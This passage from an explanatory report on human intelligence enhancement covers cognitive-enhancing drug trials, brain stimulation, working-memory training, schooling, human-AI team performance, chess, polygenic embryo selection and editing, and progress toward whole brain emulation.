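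The extra work didn't produce better answers. Participants found the best combination in about half of all attempts, and the drugs made no significant difference to that rate. The average value of their knapsacks fell on the drugs, but the estimated drop, though statistically significant, seems to be only about 0.3% of the best possible value.

Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average value gained per move. On all three drugs, it fell by about as much as it would if the puzzles had become 1.5 grades harder. But a person who finds a good answer and then makes ten more moves to check alternatives will score worse on this measure, even if the answer is unchanged. Each person's first full knapsack is better evidence, because it comes before most of the extra checking. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution, by roughly one item in every six attempts.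 The researchers concluded that people were choosing more randomly.

The drugs also seemed to reverse people's rankings. Participants whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on a drug, and vice versa. The correlation between performance on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Bowman and colleagues suggest that randomness did the most harm to people who had been working systematically, while those who had done badly gained from spending more time. If so, the people an employer would most want to enhance might benefit least.

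An earlier experiment without drugs may help explain the wasted effort. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, found that the minority of people who solved a knapsack puzzle often did so quickly but didn't seem to realise it. Someone who can't tell that they have finished doesn't know when to stop, so a drug that makes them more willing to continue could easily lead to more moves without a better answer.

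These findings need replication. The trial's apparent registration, *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), lists accuracy as the main outcome, and accuracy didn't change significantly. The researchers also made no predictions about the drugs' effects. The increase in effort is large and clear, but the reversal in rankings depends on a statistical model of data from only 40 people.

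### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a current of one or two thousandths of an amp between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire by itself, but it can make them slightly more or less likely to fire. Researchers often use it during training, in the hope that making neurons more excitable will help people learn faster. The control group does the same training with a sham device, which typically causes a brief tingling and then switches off.

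*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 such trials in healthy adults. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it, as in mental arithmetic. Real stimulation added 0.19 standard deviations to the benefit of training, equivalent to about 3 points on the IQ scale. It added 0.42 on the tasks people had practised but only 0.13 on other working-memory tasks, which wasn't significantly different from zero. The difference between these two results could also be due to chance.

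The quality of the trials is a concern. Wang and colleagues assessed the risk of bias 40 times and rated it low only once. More recently, Tobback, Saeys and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial electric stimulation fails to enhance inhibitory control*, tested several electrode arrangements on a larger sample and found no improvement in people's ability to hold back a response.

Magnetic stimulation is stronger. A coil held near the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which creates currents in the brain underneath. *Cognitive Effects Following Offline High-Frequency Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Xu, Nikolin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 53 studies with 1,507 healthy participants. The reviewers rated 38% of the studies at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the rest.

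Reviewers also disagree about which abilities magnetic stimulation improves. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Applications in the Study of Executive Functions* describes one meta-analysis that found better performance only on tasks requiring people to hold back a response, and another that also found improvements in working memory and mental flexibility. *Prolonged intermittent theta burst stimulation targeting the left prefrontal cortex and cerebellum*, a 2024 study that shares many authors with the 2023 review, reported that a longer form of stimulation applied to two parts of the brain didn't affect these abilities in healthy people.

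### Working-memory training

Working memory and intelligence test scores are closely related, so psychologists hoped that training one would raise the other. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies that tested this. People improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. On reading comprehension, arithmetic and tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, they improved by less than 0.1 on average.

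| Treatment | Tests | Effect size | Equivalent IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, one dose | All tests combined | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Methylphenidate, one dose | All tests combined | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| tDCS added to training | Trained tasks | 0.42 | 6.4 |
| tDCS added to training | Other working-memory tasks | 0.13, not significant | 2.0 |
| Working-memory training | Trained or very similar tasks | 0.8 | 12 |
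| Working-memory training | Other working-memory tasks | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Working-memory training | Abilities related to intelligence | Under 0.1 | Under 1.5 |

A company selling a training game could truthfully advertise the 12-point gain, although its customers would mostly have become better at the game. In *Limited training and transfer effects in older and young adults*, 12 sessions of training improved young adults' performance on the trained task but not on others. They also seemed to do better on a test of attention and speed simply because they had taken it before, so repeat testing alone can create an apparent benefit.

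### What a year of school adds

Schooling is the best-supported way to raise scores on intelligence tests. Researchers can't ethically assign children to miss a year of school, but laws sometimes create similar comparisons. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Men took an intelligence test when they entered military service at about 19, so economists could compare the scores of over 100,000 of them by when the reform had reached their area. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each additional year of schooling.

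A later meta-analysis combined 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. The gain depended on the stage of education and the method. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* puts the gain at 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education.

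The last figure is the least certain because it comes from comparing people who scored the same on an earlier test and then got different amounts of education. A test score is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose future graduates are truly 10 points ahead before university, and 90% of the variation in test scores within each group reflects real differences. Matching people by their early scores would remove only 9 of those 10 points, so the remaining point would look like a benefit of university.

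The evidence for younger children is stronger. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, using school entry dates to compare children of nearly the same age who had spent different amounts of time in school. More schooling improved working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge. These gains are broader than those from memory training, perhaps because a school year provides about a thousand hours of varied practice, while a typical training study provides ten.

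Schooling therefore shows that ordinary experience can usefully raise mental performance, but people in rich countries already get most of this benefit. More years of school would probably bring smaller gains and take time away from work.

### Effects these trials could miss

A treatment can have an average effect near zero and still help a few people a lot. If a drug raised the IQ of one person in a hundred by 30 points and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.3 points, far too small to detect. A trial of 40 people would have a 67% chance of including no one who benefits. Researchers would have to test many people repeatedly on both drug and placebo to find those who do, since a single high score could be luck.

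Single-dose trials also provide little evidence about taking a drug every day for years. Small improvements in learning might add up, or the body might adapt until the drug stopped working. Long-term use could cause harm that doesn't appear after a single dose.

Combinations are even harder to test. Three treatments worth 3 points each might add up to 9, or overlap and give only 3 together. Measuring how two treatments interact takes four times as many participants as measuring either one's average effect with the same precision, and most trials in this field are already too small to measure one treatment well. Some untested combination could still have a large benefit, but nothing in the existing results suggests one.

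### Person, machine and pair

AI can help people without changing their brains. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, three times methylphenidate's average effect.

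But the human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone, by an average of 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In more than 95% of cases, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

Two examples from the same laboratory show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%.

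Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes are independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% overall, the pair must have chosen the right answer on about 60% of those reviews, less often than if they had always sided with the AI. In the bird task, the same calculation shows the pair choosing correctly in 86% of such cases. The real mistakes probably weren't independent, so these figures are approximate.

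The benefit of letting a person overrule a machine can be written as

$$\text{change in accuracy} = q\,(h-m)$$

where *q* is the share of cases in which the person overrules it, *h* is how often the person is right in those cases, and *m* is how often the machine would have been. So someone who is usually worse than the machine can still help by overruling it only on the few cases where it is weak. The difficulty is in recognising those cases. Explanations and confidence ratings from the AI should have helped with this, but neither made a significant difference in the meta-analysis.

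The type of work also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 when choosing among fixed options but gained 0.19 when creating something, such as text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of work was statistically significant, but the gain alone was not, because there were only 34 results for creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, with the person providing the idea and the AI filling in routine details.

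Most of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, but later trials with chatbots show a similar problem. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

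Members of the public did worse in another 2025 study, in which Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots alone, given the full descriptions, named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their normal sources of information. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions.

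### When the human partner stopped helping in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that keep improving. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers helped the weaker player more because they caught the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would normally have exploited.

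In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, against opponents including grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computers mattered more than a strong player or a powerful computer.

People could contribute because the programs of that time calculated short sequences of moves almost perfectly but often wrongly evaluated positions whose consequences lay further ahead. A person could notice these errors, make the program examine a neglected move, and choose between programs that gave different answers.

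The programs then improved at judging positions too. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network of their own. Chess ratings predict the weaker player's average score per game from the difference in ratings, *D*:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

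The best human chess players have ratings of around 2,850, and the best programs around 3,600. With a gap of 750, the person should score 1.3 points in 100 games. The comparison is imprecise because programs mostly get their ratings by playing one another, but a person who overrules one of the best programs is now far more likely to be wrong than right.

No single match marks when human partners stopped helping chess computers. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers, still has world championships, but nearly all the top games are draws. Chess may be a draw when both sides play well, in which case the results would hide a small human contribution. Even so, people were valuable partners in 2005 and added almost nothing to the choice of moves within about 15 years.

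Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so engineers could measure and remove the programs' weaknesses more easily than in most jobs. People may stay useful longer in scientific research, where even Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 often misjudged which ideas were worth pursuing, but the same calculation applies there. A faster link between a person and an AI system would raise *q* by letting the person check and overrule more of the system's decisions. That would make the results worse if the system is right more often than the person in those cases.

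A link could still help when a person has information that the machine lacks, such as where a patient feels pain. The people in Bean's trial had such information, but a two-minute conversation at 10 bits a second carries 1,200 bits, enough to describe most symptoms. They needed to know which symptoms to mention, and a chatbot could have helped by asking better questions, without a faster connection.

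## Genetic projections: embryo selection and editing

Genetic methods would influence how the brain develops, whereas drugs and training act on a brain that has already developed. Companies already sell couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) a ranking of their embryos by predicted intelligence, which the parents use to choose one. Supporters hope that later methods could produce people more able than anyone who has ever lived. No child selected for predicted intelligence has grown up yet, so every estimate of the gain is a projection from the DNA and test results of existing people.

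### How a polygenic score works

To build a polygenic score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. For each genetic variant, they measure how much the average result changes with each extra copy a person carries. That change becomes the variant's weight, *w*. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so the researchers also adjust the weights to avoid counting one effect several times. A person can have 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant, *x*, and the score is the weighted total:

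$$S = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

The usual measure of accuracy is *r*², the share of the variation in test results that the score explains. When *r*² is 10%, the score's correlation with IQ is only 0.32. Among people with the same score, the middle 95% would still span about 56 IQ points.

A widely used public polygenic score, based on a study of about 270,000 people, explains about 5% of the variation in adult intelligence, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* reports that scores explain up to 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Two companies claim more. Herasight screens embryos for disease risks, height, longevity and IQ, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).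 It reports 16% on a short reasoning test. Its rival Nucleus Genomics claims 19% in comparisons between siblings, after correcting for measurement error in the test, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

### Why scores predict less well between siblings and across ancestries

Suppose a variant has no effect on the brain but is common in a region with excellent schools. People who carry it will do better on tests, so it will get a positive weight and help predict the results of strangers. It can't help predict which of two sisters will do better, because they went to the same schools. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains that the sisters' genetic differences come from the almost random process of inheritance. Comparing siblings therefore removes most of these misleading associations.

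The problem is worse for scores that predict years of education. Researchers have often used these scores because far more people have reported their schooling than have taken an intelligence test. The historian Emily Merchant argues in an article from UC Davis that much of the scores' predictive power comes from links between people's DNA and their childhood circumstances.

Embryos from one couple are potential siblings, so a genetic score helps in choosing among them only to the extent that it predicts differences between siblings. Herasight tested its score on 4,642 sibling pairs. The score's correlation with their test results was 0.41 when the company ignored family membership and 0.36 when it compared siblings with each other, a drop of about 12%. Other researchers have found larger drops with other scores and samples.

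Scores also lose accuracy in populations that the original study didn't include. Most variants in a score are only markers for nearby variants that affect the brain, and the markers that accompany a given causal variant differ between populations. Herasight's score was trained mainly on people of European ancestry. In American children aged 9 and 10, its effect was 34% smaller in African Americans than in European Americans, and 41% smaller in East Asian Americans, although that group had only 136 children. Because explained variation depends on the square of the effect, the score would explain less than half as much variation in either group as in European Americans.

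### The gain from choosing the best embryo

If σ is the 15-point standard deviation of IQ, the IQs that a score predicts have a standard deviation of σ*r* across the population. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's variants, which leaves half of the score's variance between siblings. Dividing the variance by two means dividing the standard deviation by √2. If the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies *eₙ* standard deviations above the average, choosing the top embryo gives an expected gain of

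$$G = e_n\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}$$

If a genetic score explains 10% of the variation in IQ, its predictions for siblings have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above their average, a gain of about 5.2 points. The gain falls to 4.5 points if the score's correlation with IQ is 12% lower within families, as in Herasight's test, and to 2.6 points if the correlation is half as high.

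Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. With the same score, choosing the best of 5 would gain 3.9 points, the best of 100 would gain 8.4, and the best of 1,000 would gain 10.9. Better scores also have diminishing returns, since a score has to explain four times as much variation to double the gain.

Real couples would often gain less than the formula predicts. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical IVF cycle produces between three and eight viable embryos. About 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, rising to 60% when she is 40. If the best of ten embryos fails to implant, using the second best, which lies 1.0 standard deviation above the average, would reduce the gain from 5.2 points to 3.4. Parents who care equally about four unrelated traits would gain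 half as much on each as they would by selecting for it alone.

No particular family can count on the average gain, either. Karavani and colleagues consider a couple with average IQs who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. They assume that genetic differences account for 60% of the variation, and that the score and the parents' IQs together capture all of that 60%. The child would still have a 95% chance of an IQ between about 88 and 125, and about a 25% chance of one below the population average.

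The researchers also tested selection on height in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families, and was shorter than the sibling average in 5.

### Published estimates and company claims

Karavani and colleagues used a polygenic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in general cognitive function among young Greek men. They paired the men's DNA to simulate couples and their embryos, and found that selecting the highest-scoring embryo would raise IQ by an average of about 2.5 points with 5 embryos and 3 points with 10.

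Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had been more optimistic five years earlier, predicting "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the following 50 years in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). Karavani and colleagues point out that Shulman and Bostrom assumed a score could capture all the genetic influences on intelligence. If these influences account for half the variation in IQ, using such a score to choose among ten embryos would gain 11.5 points.

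Other estimates fall between these. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates a limit of 9 points from ten embryos for scores that use only common variants. The geneticist Sasha Gusev gets a lower limit of about 6 points in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He uses a large study of siblings, which suggested that even the best possible score from common variants would explain only 14% of the variation within families.

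| Estimate | Variation explained | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Worked example | 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Gusev's limit, between siblings | 14% | 4.6 | 6 |
| Nucleus's claim, between siblings | 19% | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Branwen's limit | 33% | 7.1 | 9 |
| Perfect score, if genes explain half | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Nucleus advertises 14 IQ points, but this is the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. Without a score, parents would get an average embryo, so the relevant gain is about 7 points. Putting the company's 19% into the formula gives the same answer, so its arithmetic is sound, but the claim depends on whether the 19% is right.

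That figure seems to exceed Gusev's limit, but much of the difference may come from the correction for test errors. Nucleus tested its score on a brief set of verbal and numerical questions. When people take this test twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6, so some of the variation is luck, which no genetic score could predict. Nucleus removes that variation before calculating its percentage. Without the correction, its score would explain about 11 or 12% of the variation in the results, which is below Gusev's limit.

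The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents want to raise a child's ability, not the child's luck on one test. But it assumes that a few minutes of verbal and numerical questions measure the same ability as a full intelligence test. Herasight has some evidence that they do. In 736 pairs of American siblings who took ten different tests, its score had a corrected correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.46 on the brief British test.

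Outside researchers can't fully check these results because Herasight keeps secret how it built the score. Its claims are plausible, and the within-family comparisons are a good design, but the company's own employees did the work.

Independent bodies have been critical. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. This doesn't contradict the claimed average gain, because selecting by a score can raise the average while usually failing to pick the best sibling, as the height study showed. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors shouldn't yet use polygenic embryo screening. In the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*, a group that evaluated the screening as a medical test called the predictions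 "extremely uncertain" and estimated a benefit of perhaps a few IQ points.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Some researchers want much larger gains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), compares ways to create many people about 7 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally. He thinks developing advanced AI safely requires solving philosophical problems that are too hard for anyone alive. He calls his summary of the options a "table of made-up numbers", so its estimates are one person's informed guesses.

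Benson-Tilsen thinks the most promising approach is to create an embryo with an unusually large number of favourable variants. One way to do this would be to start with eggs and sperm grown from ordinary body cells. Biologists in Japan produced mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory in 2016, and healthy pups grew from them, but doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly considers this technology a priority because it would give parents more embryos to choose from. Having more embryos would by itself help only moderately, since even 100 would raise the gain in the worked example from 5.2 points to 8.4.

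Repeating the selection would help much more. A laboratory could choose the best of ten embryos, grow new eggs or sperm from its cells, combine them with those from another selected embryo, and choose again. Each round would add about 1.1 standard deviations to the polygenic score, so ten rounds would add about 11 if the gains didn't shrink, but in practice they would as the selected embryos became more alike. The laboratory wouldn't have to wait 25 years between rounds for a human generation to grow up. Benson-Tilsen favours a version that selects among reshuffled half-sets of chromosomes, without making an embryo each time. He guesses very roughly that it could add 10 standard deviations in a few months for about $100,000.

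Another proposal is to choose individual chromosomes. A parent has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes and passes on a mixture of the two. A laboratory would instead take the better copy of each one from each parent. The better of two draws averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so if all chromosomes matter equally, 46 such choices would add 0.56 × √46, or 3.8 standard deviations. With a score that explains 10% of the variation, that would add about 18 IQ points, more than three times the gain from choosing among ten embryos.

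Benson-Tilsen calculates that selecting for 10 standard deviations on a genetic score would add about 50 IQ points. The score explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is at least a third, and 10 standard deviations on the score would raise IQ by about 3.3. But he uses the score's accuracy among unrelated people. If it were half as accurate within families, the gain would be about 25 points. Even a 50-point gain is less than half of his goal of 7 standard deviations (105 points), so children would fall short of it unless their parents were already exceptional.

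The main obstacle, according to Benson-Tilsen, is making a cell that can develop into a healthy baby. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the distinct patterns of marks that eggs and sperm carry to develop normally. A laboratory-grown cell can have a perfect DNA sequence but the wrong marks, and Benson-Tilsen says nobody fully understands how to fix them. One possible workaround is to use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the right marks.

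### Editing embryos and adult brains

Gene editing would change variants directly instead of choosing among those the parents pass on. The best-known method, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to bring a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, sometimes using a new sequence that the scientist supplies.

Editing requires more knowledge than selection. A company can select embryos using a genetic marker because an embryo that inherits the marker usually also inherits the nearby variant that affects intelligence. If a scientist edits only the marker, that variant stays the same and intelligence doesn't change. Researchers know many of the regions of the genome that influence intelligence, but often don't know which variant within a region is responsible.

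Editing would also require many changes. Suppose 10,000 variants, each with the same effect and carried on half of all chromosomes, account for half the variation in IQ. Changing one copy of one variant would then add only 0.15 points, and 100 successful edits would add 15. If only one in five of the edited variants actually affected IQ, the gain would be 3 points. Real effects differ in size, so editing the variants with the largest effects first would add more points per edit, if scientists could identify them.

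Every edit also risks damaging DNA at the target or cutting it elsewhere. If each had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, 100 edits would have a 63% chance of causing it at least once. An edit may also change only some of an embryo's cells, and a test of a few cells could miss the difference.

Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and adults can consent. But the gene editor would have to get past the skull or the brain's protective barriers and reach billions of neurons. If it reached half of the neurons and made half of the intended changes in each, only a quarter of the edits would happen. Many genes that affect intelligence also act while the brain is developing, so changing them later may have no effect. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adult editing is a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. No one has shown that such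 editing can improve a healthy person's intelligence.

### Side effects and the limits of extrapolation

Many variants affect more than one trait. Karavani and colleagues warn that variants linked to higher intelligence are also linked to autism and anorexia, and that breeding cattle and chickens for production has caused serious health problems. Herasight found that American children with higher scores had slightly fewer autistic symptoms, less hyperactivity and fewer sleep problems. That is somewhat reassuring, but the company compared children from different families, so home circumstances could explain part of the result.

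Gusev describes British data in which the genetic effects on a child's own intelligence had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the parents' genetic variants. Taken literally, this would mean that genes that make a child more intelligent tend to make a parent provide a worse environment for intelligence. Gusev doubts this and thinks the scores probably contain some error that researchers don't yet understand. If so, selecting strongly on a score could also select for the error.

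For a gain of 5 points these risks are probably small, since the chosen embryo could have been the couple's child anyway. A score 10 standard deviations above the average is different because no one conceived naturally would have one. In the simple model with 10,000 equal variants, an average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, and someone 10 standard deviations higher would have only about 700 more, so there are plenty of favourable variants left to combine. But their benefits might stop adding together, and a variant that is harmless in an ordinary brain might cause problems among hundreds of others that push development in the same direction.

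The safest test would be to increase the score gradually and watch how the children develop. Each step would take years, and problems that appear in middle age would take decades to find.

### Whether smaller gains are worth pursuing

Benson-Tilsen dismisses brain-computer interfaces, drugs and brain training as "weaksauce". Critics have asked why he doesn't pursue small improvements first, since they should be easier. He has replied that these are often improvements in alertness or focus rather than general intelligence, and that the effects of stimulants don't accumulate when someone takes several together. He also thinks any method with good evidence of raising general intelligence could probably be made stronger.

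He supports his preference for large gains with a calculation about people with IQs of at least 160. If a random tenth of the population gained half a standard deviation, the number of such people would rise by about 60%. If only a hundredth gained 3 standard deviations, it would rise about fiftyfold. Large gains can therefore matter even without the near-universal uptake at which small average gains matter most.

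The calculation is right for a bell curve, but it compares a modest treatment with one that doesn't exist. It also assumes that a person engineered to have an IQ of 160 would be as useful as someone who has that IQ naturally. Benson-Tilsen concedes that he isn't very confident in his argument, and that even a weak treatment for adults could help researchers much sooner than a genetic method.

### Ethics, law and the wait for results

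A child can't consent to genetic changes, and editing could pass mistakes on to later generations. Many people find embryo selection easier to accept because it creates no new variants, but rich parents could use it to buy an advantage, and parents might come to treat children as products. Selection for intelligence is especially controversial because of the history of eugenics, when governments forcibly sterilised people they considered unfit. Some philosophers reject these objections, including Julian Savulescu, who argued in 2001 that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life.

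Laws on embryo selection vary widely between countries. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed them in 2019, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only for serious medical conditions, and China and Israel didn't allow selection for traits such as intelligence. The United States had no such rule. According to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, American companies still face few consequences for misleading claims and have no agreed standard of accuracy to meet. Embryo editing is more restricted. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

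Embryo selection, as companies now sell it, would have little effect on a country's overall ability. About one in 40 American babies is conceived through IVF. If each of them gained 5 IQ points, the average for all American newborns would rise by about an eighth of a point.

The results would also come late. A child selected in 2026 would turn 25 in about 2052, just starting a research career. If repeated selection took another ten years to develop, the first people born through it would start research careers in the 2060s. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the delay but thinks there is probably enough time before AI makes genetic enhancement irrelevant. AI developers release new models every few months, so genetic enhancement could help people keep control of AI only if AI progress were much slower than it is now or if governments held it back for decades.

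## Brain maps and simulations: whether emulation could remove biological limits

Drugs, implants and embryo selection all leave a person with a biological brain. Whole brain emulation would replace it with software, which doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on 20 watts. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

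A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

### From living tissue to software

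Researchers start by recording activity in the living brain. They then kill the animal, fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows every fibre from one image to the next. If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can attach the rest of the axon to the wrong cell. People therefore have to check the software's work, a step called proofreading.

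The finished map, or connectome, records which neurons touch and at how many points. As Jin explains, it doesn't show the strength of each contact, how learning changes it, or how the network responds to chemicals released into the brain. Modellers have to infer all this before they can run the network and compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's. They have little data to work from, because no team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

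Biologists published a map of the worm's wiring in 1986, but that hasn't been enough to emulate the worm. The best models now reproduce basic behaviour, such as a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. When another team stimulated the worm's neurons and watched how the others responded, signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

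### What the fly map can predict

In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published a complete wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but proofreading took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. Each model neuron accumulates input, gradually leaks it away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of neuron *i*'s effect on neuron *j* is

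$$w_{ij} = s_i\,n_{ij}\,W$$

where *n* is the number of synapses between them, *s* is +1 if neuron *i* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is the same everywhere in the brain. The team fitted only *W*. They set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove the motor neuron for feeding to about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then activated or silenced other cells in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. According to a 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of 164 predictions were correct. Shiu is also an author of that report, so this isn't an outside assessment. The result is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and it suggests that wiring determines a great deal. However, most of the tests involved feeding and antenna grooming, which use fairly direct paths from sensation to movement. The model's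 neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, and said it had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon based its brain model on Shiu's published one. The new part was the model's connection to a simulated body, which Eon hadn't released at the time.

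That connection is the weakest part of the claim. A fly's brain controls its legs through a nerve cord, which the FlyWire map leaves out. The cord contains about 33,000 of the 166,000 neurons in a male's central nervous system. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's Andregg acknowledges that the company couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Eon instead took brain activity already known to accompany certain movements and connected it to NeuroMechFly, a body model that other researchers had trained to walk. So the video can't show how much of the walking came from the fly's own wiring.

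Two weeks later, the preprint *The digital sphinx* described a network, based on a worm's connectome, that learned to control a virtual fly's body. A reviewer took it as a reply to Eon's "grandiose claims". Eon doesn't seem to have trained its fly in the same way, so the experiment doesn't reproduce Eon's method. But it does show that lifelike movement is poor evidence of a correct brain model, since a network based on a different animal's connectome can produce it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest than the announcement and describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Joining the two models was useful engineering, but the result isn't an emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

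### Mouse and human tissue

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain, published in 2025 by the MICrONS project, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is nearly as many neurons as a fly has, with about 12 times as many synapses per neuron. Before preserving the tissue, the team recorded activity from about 75,000 neurons, so researchers can compare what a cell did with how it was connected. By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons.

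Much larger simulations exist, but they don't copy a particular brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections because no complete wiring map of a mouse brain exists. The simulation is good evidence that computers can handle a network of this size, but it doesn't show that the network would remember what any real mouse had learned.

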